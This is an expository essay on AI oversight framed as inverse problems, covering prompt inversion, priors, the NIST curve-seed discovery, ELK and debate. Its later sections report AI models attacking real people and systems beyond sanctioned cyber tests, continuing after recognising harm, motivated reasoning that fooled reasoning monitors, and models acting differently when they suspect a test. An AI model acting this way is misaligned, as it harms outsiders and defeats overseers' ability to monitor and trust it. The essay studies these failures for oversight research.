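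*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the standard design of language model, two different prompts almost never produce the same internal state. For two prompts to collide in this way, the model's weights would have to satisfy an exact equation. Randomly chosen starting weights have zero probability of doing so, just as a dart with an infinitely fine point has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line. The researchers show that ordinary training doesn't change this. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts across six models and found no collisions.

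One method for recovering a prompt from a model's hidden states works one token at a time. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the method runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and repeats the search for the next one. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials, while there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. On 100 prompts of this length, the method recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It also tolerates noise, as long as the error in each state is less than half the distance between the states of the two most similar candidates.

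This problem is therefore well-posed, which makes the residual much more informative. With x₁ + x₂ = 10, a residual of zero showed only that a pair was in the feasible set. Here the feasible set has one member, so a proposed prompt that reproduces the hidden states must be the right one. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used the residual to detect mistakes in a different recovery method, which recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly at its most thorough setting. By the end of a prompt, the total residual was about ten billion times as large for failed recoveries as for successful ones, so failures could be detected without the original text.

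*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are invertible only if we restrict the possible inputs. A search that can use any numbers as input can find some that give nearly the same output but look nothing like the original. The theorem also assumes exact hidden states, but computers round them. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the number of possible prompts exceeds this once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens, so some long prompts must share a final state. The method avoids this problem because it uses the states at every token.

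An outsider usually can't see a model's hidden states, but may see the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that these probabilities determine the final hidden state up to a linear transformation. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, so enough ratios give enough equations to solve for it. By contrast, methods that use only the text of the model's answer recover the prompt only approximately, according to Nikolaou and colleagues.

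These results concern the prompts a model is given, not its training data. Nikolaou and colleagues contrast them with a 2024 argument by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights are not personal data. Their theorem doesn't address that argument, but it implies that a company storing hidden states is in effect storing its users' prompts.

### Why a reason is harder to recover than an input

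A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a known list, and the forward map is the model itself, which the overseer can run on any candidate prompt. Reasons are harder to recover because nobody has a complete list of the reasons a model could have, or an agreed rule for predicting the pattern of activity a reason would produce. In the XOR experiment, the researchers knew the inputs, the weights and the activity of every neuron, but still had tens of thousands of explanations to choose from.

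Because hidden states preserve the whole prompt, they are poor evidence of which parts of it affected the answer. Suppose an overseer recovers a prompt and finds the sentence about the Stanford professor in it. The hidden states would contain that sentence whether the model relied on it, considered and rejected it, or ignored it. A probe that detects the professor's opinion has the same weakness. Asking the question again without the sentence would show whether it affected the answer, but not whether the model deferred to an expert or repeated the last option it had read.

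## Choosing an assumption to settle the ambiguity

When several causes fit the evidence, an overseer who needs a single answer has to add an assumption. Doctors do this when they use their knowledge of what bodies usually look like to interpret a blurred scan. A manager who sees that an agent deleted a log file might assume it did so to save disk space. The assumption is called a prior, and mathematicians call choosing an answer this way regularization. A typical method penalizes each candidate for being unlikely or complicated, then picks the one that best combines a low penalty with a good fit to the evidence.

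### Regularizing two equations

The two nearly identical equations described earlier had the solution (1, 1) when the second reading was 2.01, and (0, 2) when it was 2.02. Suppose the readings are 2 and 2.02, and we prefer small numbers. We can then look for the pair that minimises

(x₁ + x₂ − 2)² + (x₁ + 1.01x₂ − 2.02)² + 0.01(x₁² + x₂²).

The first two terms are the squared residual. The last is the penalty, which grows with the size of the unknowns, and its weight is 0.01. This method is Tikhonov regularization, after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. At the minimum, a small change in either unknown makes no difference to the total, which gives two new equations:

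2.01x₁ + 2.01x₂ = 4.02

2.01x₁ + 2.0301x₂ = 4.0402.

Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.0201x₂ = 0.0202, so the answer is about (0.995, 1.005). It is also much more stable. If the second reading falls to 2.01, x₂ changes by only 0.005, whereas before it changed by 1.

Regularization can make the answer better or worse, depending on the true values. If the true pair is (1, 1), the second instrument read 0.01 too high, and regularization has almost completely corrected the error. If the true pair is (0, 2), both readings were perfect, and regularization has made each unknown wrong by nearly 1. The readings, the answer and the residual are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which pair is true. We can't use the answer's stability either, because it comes from the penalty.

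The weight is another choice. With a weight of 0.0001 the answer is about (0.80, 1.20), and with 0.000001 it is about (0.04, 1.96). The sum of the two numbers stays within 0.005 of 2 throughout, because the readings determine it well.

### What the prior contributes

Bayes' theorem lets us interpret the penalty as an assumption about the unknowns. Suppose that measurement errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of σ, and that before seeing the readings we expect each unknown to be within about τ of zero, also on a bell curve. Tikhonov's method with a weight of σ²/τ² then picks the most probable pair. If we expect the unknowns to be within about 1 of zero, a weight of 0.01 corresponds to typical measurement errors of 0.1.

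With instruments accurate to 0.01, the same formula gives a weight of 0.0001 and the answer (0.80, 1.20). Another standard rule raises the weight until the residual is as large as the expected error, which brings the weight back to about 0.01 and gives the answer (0.995, 1.005). Both rules are sensible, but their values for x₁ differ by almost 0.2.

A Bayesian calculation also shows how uncertain the answer still is. With σ = 0.1 and τ = 1, the readings reduce our uncertainty about the sum of the unknowns by 95%, but about their difference by only 0.1%, so our beliefs about the difference barely change. The estimate for x₁ is 0.995 give or take 0.7, which leaves 0 well within the plausible range. Reporting only the most probable pair hides this uncertainty.

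When the data carry no information about a question, the answer is the prior. Suppose an overseer believes that 95% of log deletions are harmless tidying and 5% are attempts to hide a mistake. If both motives would lead to the same command, seeing the command leaves the probability of tidying at 95%. That may be a good estimate, but it describes log deletions in general, and the overseer has learned nothing about this agent's motive.

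### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

A prior can also be very successful, as a recent discovery in cryptography shows. In 2000 the US standards institute, NIST, published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. John Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives their form as

y² = x³ − 3x + b,

with arithmetic on remainders after division by a large prime. Anyone can recompute b by putting a published number, called a seed, through a scrambling function. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds, and as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, it gave no explanation of where they came from.

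The scrambling function stopped the agency from choosing b directly, but the agency could still have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about. Cryptographers had reason to worry, because according to Cook the NSA did put a backdoor in another NIST standard, a random number generator. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had produced the seeds, remembered making them from a joke phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People spent years trying such phrases, and none reproduced a seed.

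In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found the true source of the seeds. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes the search. Claude guessed that the seeds came from one of the random number generators common in the 1990s. In some seeds for a related family of curves, every 32-bit block began with a zero, which would happen by chance once in 5,810 times. One common generator returns 31-bit numbers, so the first bit of each block would always be zero. Claude then used a standard algebraic method to work out the generator's internal state from the fragments in the other seeds. This kind of generator can be run backwards as easily as forwards, so Claude could trace it back to its starting value, which turned out to be the time on the computer's clock.

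The best-known curve, P-256, has a seed of 20 bytes. To reproduce it, you start the generator with 871696354, the clock's reading in seconds for the early hours of 16 August 1997, and take its output 20 bytes at a time. The 1,842nd batch is the published seed. Valsorda (2026), who had offered a bounty for the answer, reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that a new program written to check the claim confirmed it. The clock reading and the position in the sequence are a certificate that a short program can check, even though finding them took ingenuity and a great deal of computing.

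Such a match could hardly be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If we allow any starting time in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 10,000 batches after it, there are about 6.3 × 10¹¹ candidate seeds. There are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible 20-byte strings. If the real seed had come from some unrelated process, the chance that any candidate would match it is about 4 in 10³⁷. Even if the searchers had tried a million different generators, the chance would still be only about 4 in 10³¹. Claude matched ten seeds this way, using six clock readings.

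The length of the seed is essential. With a seed of only 20 bits, there would have been about a million possible seeds, and some 600,000 of the candidates would have matched by chance. The solution is unique here because there are far fewer candidate causes than possible observations.

The prior also had a smaller role than in Tikhonov's method. It guided Claude's search, but the match with the published seeds established the answer. The joke-phrase theory was also a prior, and although it was wrong, it didn't produce a false answer because no phrase passed the check. Tikhonov's method lacks this protection because it always returns a pair, and that pair can fit the readings to within their error even when the prior is wrong.

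Some ambiguity remains about the curves. Valsorda found that the generator had also produced 11 other seeds that met the known criteria but never appeared in the standards, and nobody knows why. Someone could also have chosen the clock reading on purpose. But Valsorda calculates that being able to choose any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds after it, would have given the NSA barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options. The best-known theory of how the NSA could have planted a weakness required about 70 bits. If a weak curve turns up once in 2⁷⁰ tries, a billion tries would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding one. So the evidence rules out that method of sabotage, though it doesn't prove that the agency's motives were innocent.

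### Any aim fits any behaviour

Recovering an agent's aims is harder because there is no short list of candidates to check. An overseer might instead choose the simplest theory that fits an AI system's behavior, just as scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines this idea. The paper is about machines that try to learn what people want, but the same mathematics applies to a person trying to learn a machine's aims.

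Armstrong and Mindermann start from the fact that real agents make mistakes. To explain an agent's behaviour, we therefore need both a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns rewards into actions. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and errors. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

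In the reward ambiguities described earlier, the observer knew or assumed the agent's planner and could remove many of the ambiguities by watching the agent in new environments. When the planner is unknown, even complete knowledge of what the agent would do in every situation leaves all reward functions possible. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if someone has to act on the agent's behalf without further assumptions, then whatever they do, the loss for some reward function will be at least half the largest loss possible. This is the same fraction as in the half-diameter bound.

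Many of these explanations are absurd, so it is reasonable to hope that simplicity would exclude them. But three of the most absurd are also very simple. For an agent that always tests its code before shipping it, they are:

- The agent wants nothing. Its planner ignores all rewards and tests first out of blind habit.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does. Each action it takes earns 1, any other action earns 0, and the planner picks whatever earns most at that moment.
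- The agent hates everything it does. Each action it takes earns −1, any other action earns 0, and the planner always picks the worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program for the agent's behaviour is a million bits long. Running a fitting explanation's planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so an explanation of 900,000 bits would give a shorter program for the behaviour, which is impossible. Any explanation that fits must therefore be about a million bits long or longer. Each of the three absurd explanations is just the behaviour program with a few lines added, so no explanation that fits, including the true one, can be much shorter.

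Opposite aims are equally hard to tell apart. We can turn any explanation into another by reversing both the reward function and the planner, which adds only two minus signs. An agent that pursues a goal with some skill becomes one that wants the opposite and fails to get it, but its behaviour is exactly the same. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and bets against Bob, who has been playing confidently. Two opposite aims predict the same bet. Alice may want to win Bob's money and have worked out that her hand is probably better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better still.

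One important limit of the result is that program length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is written as "0" and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

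The other limit is that an explanation that is "not much shorter" can still be much more probable. A common form of simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of length. A difference of 50 bits then makes one explanation about 10¹⁵ times as likely as another, and the proof allows a difference of that size in either direction. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is probably the longer one, because it has to record how strong each of the agent's biases is. They prove that simplicity can't be relied on to pick the true explanation, but not that it will always pick an absurd one.

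People nonetheless judge one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. One might be that somebody who groans after losing a game wanted to win it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, with plenty of data, would be enough to infer the rest.

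That remedy is less certain to work for an overseer of AI. People develop their assumptions about each other over a lifetime of dealing with other people, whose minds resemble their own. An AI system trained on human writing may produce words of disappointment without having anything that works like a human wish. The overseer could still adopt normative assumptions about AI systems, but would need some other reason to believe them.

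### Honest reporters and human simulators

The same difficulty arises when an overseer asks an AI system what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain it with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. An AI system operates the building's defences, and the owner watches through a camera. The system's predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good.

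A forecast that shows the diamond in place doesn't always mean the diamond is safe, because some actions would let a thief take it while the camera shows a false picture. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering somehow. The owner therefore wants a second component, a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

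The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases where people are sure of the answer, but at least two reporters would do perfectly on those cases. An honest one, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, looks up what the predictor has computed and puts it into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | In the training data? | Honest reporter's answer | Human simulator's answer |
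|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers in training, so they get the same score, and the score can't determine which one training will produce. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

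The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the human simulator in terms that match the theory of inverse problems. The state of the world determines what a person sees, and the human simulator works backwards from what the person sees to the state of the world. It answers as a person would from the video alone, using that person's prior to fill in what the video leaves out. In the faked case, that prior includes the belief that cameras usually show what is in front of them.

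This ambiguity is less complete than the one about aims, because the honest reporter and the human simulator give different answers about the faked picture, and the diamond's actual location determines which is right. But the owner can't use such cases for training without knowing where the diamond is. A better prior would therefore have to pick out the honest reporter by some property other than its answers.

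### Penalties that might favour honesty

One candidate is to assume that the honest reporter is simpler than the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the honest reporter only has to locate each fact in the predictor. Training could therefore penalise complicated reporters. Christiano and colleagues answer that the size of the human simulator depends only on the human model, whereas an honest reporter may have to grow with the predictor. Suppose the human simulator needs a million lines of code. An honest reporter might need 100,000 lines to translate from a simple predictor, but ten million if the predictor represents the room as atoms and fields. In the second case, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

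Another option is to penalise computing time. The human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for each question, while the honest reporter can reuse work the predictor has already done. This fails if the reasoning in the training questions is easy, because the human simulator then needs little computation, while the honest reporter may have to search a huge predictor for the answer. Christiano and colleagues found this more promising than penalising complexity, because they couldn't rule out that a clever set of training questions would make honesty the quicker strategy.

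They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, and early that year the Alignment Research Center, where they worked, ran a contest. *Prizes for ELK proposals* called the problem "unsolved in the worst case". A proposal could win by handling every known counterexample, even if a new one defeated it. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000.

One winner used the instability of inverse problems. In a series of imagined thefts, the thief raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up in the first theft, half a second in the next, then a quarter, until it rises too fast for the camera to catch. An honest reporter's answers hardly change from one theft to the next. The human simulator reports a theft each time until the camera can no longer catch the screen going up, then switches to reporting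 that all is well. Training could penalise reporters that change their answers sharply when the predictor's internal state has changed only slightly.

The Alignment Research Center found a counterexample to this too. A predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change inside the predictor but a large change in the world it describes. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly, and the human simulator might be smoother.

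Another winning idea was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, keeping each reporter close to the one before. An honest reporter for a simple predictor might then stay honest as the predictor improved. But a predictor may start representing the world in a completely new way alongside its old one. An honest reporter would have to learn to translate the new representation from scratch, and adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler.

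The Alignment Research Center describes counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the contest entries. Each counterexample is an imagined world chosen to make a method fail, and the center accepts that such situations may never come up in practice. The contest therefore shows that the wrong reporter can have several plausible marks of honesty, including simplicity, speed and smoothness, but not that ordinary training produces human simulators.

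### Testing an assumption

An overseer can rarely do without a prior, but can find out how much a verdict depends on it, most easily by changing the prior and seeing whether the verdict changes. For the two equations with readings of 2 and 2.02, we could prefer pairs close to (3, −1) instead of pairs close to (0, 0). With the same weight of 0.01, the answer moves from (0.995, 1.005) to (3, −0.985). The difference between the unknowns stays close to whatever value the prior favors, while their sum only changes from 2 to 2.015, so an overseer could rely on the sum but not on the difference.

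The elliptic-curve seeds easily pass this test. Even if a sceptic had put the odds against the clock theory at a billion to one, a match with one of 6.3 × 10¹¹ equally likely candidates, out of 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, would leave odds of about 10²⁷ to one in its favour. The verdict on the deleted log file fails, because an overseer who starts at 50% or 95% ends at the same figure. Medical images can also fail. Iagaru and colleagues note that a detail in a reconstructed image may look reasonable under one prior and wrong under another.

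Reaching the same conclusion from different priors is reassuring only if those priors cover the serious possibilities. Ten people who all assume that the SmartVault's camera works may disagree about everything else and still reach the same wrong conclusion about the diamond.

The overseer can also check whether the data changed the prior at all. Iagaru and colleagues mention methods for detecting false details in images by comparing a program's estimates before and after it receives the scanner's readings. The comparison has to include the spread of possible answers as well as the best guess, since good evidence may leave the best guess unchanged and only narrow the spread. In the two equations, the readings hardly reduced the uncertainty about the difference, so any firm statement about it comes almost entirely from the prior.

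An overseer who uses a language model as a judge usually can't inspect its beliefs directly, but can change the evidence it is given. Suppose the judge concludes from an agent's log that the agent acted in good faith. The overseer could replace the log with one from an agent known to have cheated. If the verdict stays the same, the judge is probably relying on a general assumption about agents, or on the agent's own account of what it did. If the verdict changes, the log had some influence, though the judge may still have misunderstood it.

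The last test has no equivalent in medical imaging, because tissue doesn't change in order to look healthy. Training an AI system, however, can favour whatever an overseer takes as a sign of innocence. Suppose that honest agents write tidy logs 90% of the time and dishonest ones 30% of the time. An overseer who starts with a 10% estimate that an agent is dishonest should lower it to about 3.6% after seeing a tidy log. Then suppose the developer rewards tidy logs until both kinds of agent write them 95% of the time. A tidy log should now leave the estimate at 10%, but an overseer who still uses the old rates will lower it to about 3.6%.

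The Alignment Research Center advised contestants to expect counterexamples in which "you get what you train for", where a model chooses its answers purely to score well. An overseer can test a prior the same way by asking what a dishonest system would look like if training had rewarded it for seeming honest under that prior. If it would look the same as an honest system, the overseer can no longer use the prior to tell them apart.

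How far a system can exploit a prior also depends on how much freedom it has. The NSA would have had barely 30 bits of freedom in choosing a seed that looked innocent under the clock theory. An AI system writing a long explanation has much more. With two equally natural phrasings at only 100 places, it can choose among 2¹⁰⁰ versions, and training can select the ones overseers find most convincing.

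## Getting evidence that makes the question answerable

If no reasonable assumption settles a question, the overseer needs more evidence that would differ depending on the answer. Suppose we know that x₁ + x₂ = 10 and can take one more measurement. If we measure x₁ − x₂ and get 2, then x₁ must be 6 and x₂ must be 4. Measuring 2x₁ + 2x₂ wouldn't help, because every pair that sums to 10 gives 20. An overseer can add informative measurements in several ways, some of which must be set up before the work starts.

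### Certificates and simpler designs

An overseer can sometimes avoid a question about motives by changing what the agent has to hand over. Someone who asks for a semiprime can insist on receiving its factors too, and then doesn't need to know whether the generator was honest. Similarly, suppose the online shop's programmer fears that the agent might use the cache to expose customers' details. The shop could accept only caches that store pages from a fixed list, which includes no pages with personal details. The programmer then has to check only the list and the few lines of code that enforce it. The programmer still doesn't know the agent's motives, but whatever they are, a cache that passes this check can't expose those details.

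A rule like this could have prevented much of the suspicion about the elliptic-curve seeds. If NIST had told the NSA in advance to take the seeds from the digits of π, anyone could have checked them in 2000. People might still have asked who chose π, but choosing among a few famous constants gives a saboteur only a few bits of freedom.

The shop's rule excludes caches that might have been faster, and an agent may have to work harder on a certificate than on the task itself. A certificate also covers only the property that somebody thought to ask about. For example, the list of pages doesn't prevent the shop from showing an old price. Some honest work, such as a story that isn't copied, has no certificate at all.

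### Records of the process

If the shop's server logs every file the agent opens, the programmer can look up whether the agent read the speed test before choosing a cache, instead of having to infer it. This works as long as the log is complete and the agent can't edit it. The programmer still can't tell from the log how the agent interpreted the test, since a careful agent and one looking for a loophole might both read it. Similarly, a list of the sources an agent consulted helps to detect plagiarism, but a model can reproduce a story it remembers from training without opening anything.

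Records that the agent doesn't write itself are especially valuable. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of AI models when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that some of the models had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents shows how much work reading the records can take. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. A person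 working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review them at one minute each. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, though it would have missed any transcript in which the first stage found no sign of internet access.

A model that reads the records can be misled by another model's account of its own conduct. Anthropic used the three incidents it had studied in depth to test monitors that read a model's reasoning. The monitors missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its environment was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

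### Watching the agent in chosen environments

An overseer can also choose the situations in which to observe an agent. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved in 2016 that doing so can remove most of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose an agent cares about three outcomes. It most wants to ship tested code, and it would rather ship untested code than nothing. Only the relative sizes of rewards affect its choices, so we can set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. The overseer wants to know the value v of shipping untested code, and offers the agent a choice:

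- ship the untested code for certain, or
- take a gamble that ships tested code with probability p and otherwise ships nothing.

The gamble is worth p on average, so the agent takes it whenever p is greater than v. If v is 0.3, the agent takes the gamble at p = 0.5 and declines it at p = 0.25, so v must lie between the two. The overseer next tries 0.375 and keeps halving the range. After ten choices, the range is less than 0.001 wide. An agent that regarded untested code as worse than shipping nothing would reveal this by taking the gamble however small p was.

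Amin and Singh show that if the overseer can freely decide what each action leads to, a small number of experiments recovers the reward function as fully as possible, leaving unknown only its scale and zero point, which don't affect what the agent does. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. In practice, an overseer can usually build only some environments. Amin and Singh show that choosing the most informative remaining one at each step then works nearly as well as the best possible plan.

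The result assumes that the agent always makes the best choice for its own aims, and that the overseer knows this. Suppose instead that untested code is worth 0.4 to the agent, but the agent treats a 30% chance as if it were 40%. It will switch to the gamble at p = 0.3, and the overseer will conclude that untested code is worth 0.3. More experiments will make this wrong answer more precise. If the overseer knows nothing about how the agent's aims lead to its choices, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies, and every reward function still fits those choices. An agent that recognises the experiment may also choose differently than it would in real use.

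### Replaying an incident with different information

An overseer can test whether something caused an agent's behaviour by changing that thing and seeing whether the behaviour changes. After the July incident, AISI used this method to test an explanation the model had suggested.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so perhaps it had made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real.

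Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this as follows:

1. They took the transcript to a point just before a harmful step and condensed it into a summary. Models often continue long tasks from such summaries, because the full transcript grows too long for them to process.
2. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary. Then they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet.
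3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model made up the results of its actions, so nothing could reach the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules of the test.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was against the rules. But it kept attacking just as often as before, and even with all 16 additions it attacked in all 25 runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly reduced attacks by a large amount, unlike the information about the maintainer.

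The model continued the same conduct even when it could say that the belief was false, so a mistaken belief is not enough to explain it. The belief may still have influenced the original incident. Mythos 5 may also have had a strong tendency to finish whatever it had started, and if each was enough on its own to cause the action, removing the belief would change nothing. The model gave its answers in step 4 in a separate conversation, so they don't prove what it was relying on while it worked. The wording of the question also mattered for some models. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked even though they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

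Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and judged 15 kinds of reason invalid. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 noted that the maintainer's software came with an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers have such files, so the file doesn't help distinguish a real maintainer from a simulated one. In 34% of answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise must have a solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model was probably engaging in a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching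 whatever conclusions helped complete a task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

### Similar conduct with different causes

Anthropic's assessment reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5. Anthropic had told the models in its incidents they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

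By then Anthropic had replayed parts of three incidents with changes, and the models had responded differently:

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | The model said the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but acted outside its test environment about as often as before (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | The model abandoned its original route every time, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
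| Opus 4.7 | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | The model attacked much less often |
| Internal research model | Replaced a real company's name with an invented one | The share of replays in which it stopped fell from 5.5% to zero |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | It stopped every time |

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Information about permission therefore helped, while telling it that the target was real would not have. The internal model rarely responded to evidence that its target was real unless that evidence was overwhelming. It had stopped on its own in the original incident, which looked reassuring, but the replays showed that this was unusual. When Anthropic gave it explicit permission to abandon a broken task, it did so every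 time within four turns of losing its original target.

In another experiment, Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and judged that 79% of them came from real systems. In the original transcript, it had clearly described only about 1% that way. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but something about its situation during the incident made it much less likely to do so.

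Momentum may have been part of the cause. Anthropic inserted a reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The reminder's position might also explain why one clear line directly before the next action stopped the model's original plan in Anthropic's experiment, while 16 additions scattered through a long summary had no effect in AISI's. The experiments concern different incidents, though, so this is only a plausible explanation.

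A weakness of replays is that they are themselves simulations. If a model notices this, its statement that nothing is real is correct, and its behavior may not show what it would do in a real situation. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident for this reason. In a second study, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios, and Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

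A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The three newer models also recognised far more often that the scenarios might be a test of alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Better alignment and better detection of tests would both reduce attacks, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed to the decline.

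### Debate between AI systems

Sometimes the overseer has all the evidence but can't examine it all. In debate, one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges a narrow point on which the two disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a large code change. The critic claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, which relies on an outside library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company is running a different version. The judge can settle this by looking up which version the company is running, without reading the whole change.

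This works if the critic can find the flaw. But a dishonest debater can sometimes build an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither side can locate. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the whole numbers from 2 up to the large number's square root into a thousand ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor of the large number. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the ranges. The opponent can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal where the factors are. If the rules require the opponent to pick out a false claim, the chance of choosing the right range is one in a thousand. Here the opponent could explain the test to the judge instead, but many questions have no such test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note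 that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

One remedy, from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. Whoever wrote a code change would have to document every piece thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. Such a certificate takes a great deal of work to produce, and it gives up the main advantage of debate, that the judge and the debaters can concentrate on a small part of the argument.

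Prover-estimator debate instead makes the prover find the error. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true, without having to say which ones are false. The prover then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the prover can't find a wrong probability, the estimator wins.

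In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. These probabilities imply one expected false claim among the thousand, which is enough to reject the argument. The prover hasn't located the factor either. Suppose it picks a range at random and challenges 99.9% as too low. The estimate will be too low by 0.1 percentage points 999 times out of 1,000 and too high by 99.9 points the other time, so on average the prover gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities in which the prover can't detect errors, using not much more computation than the prover does.

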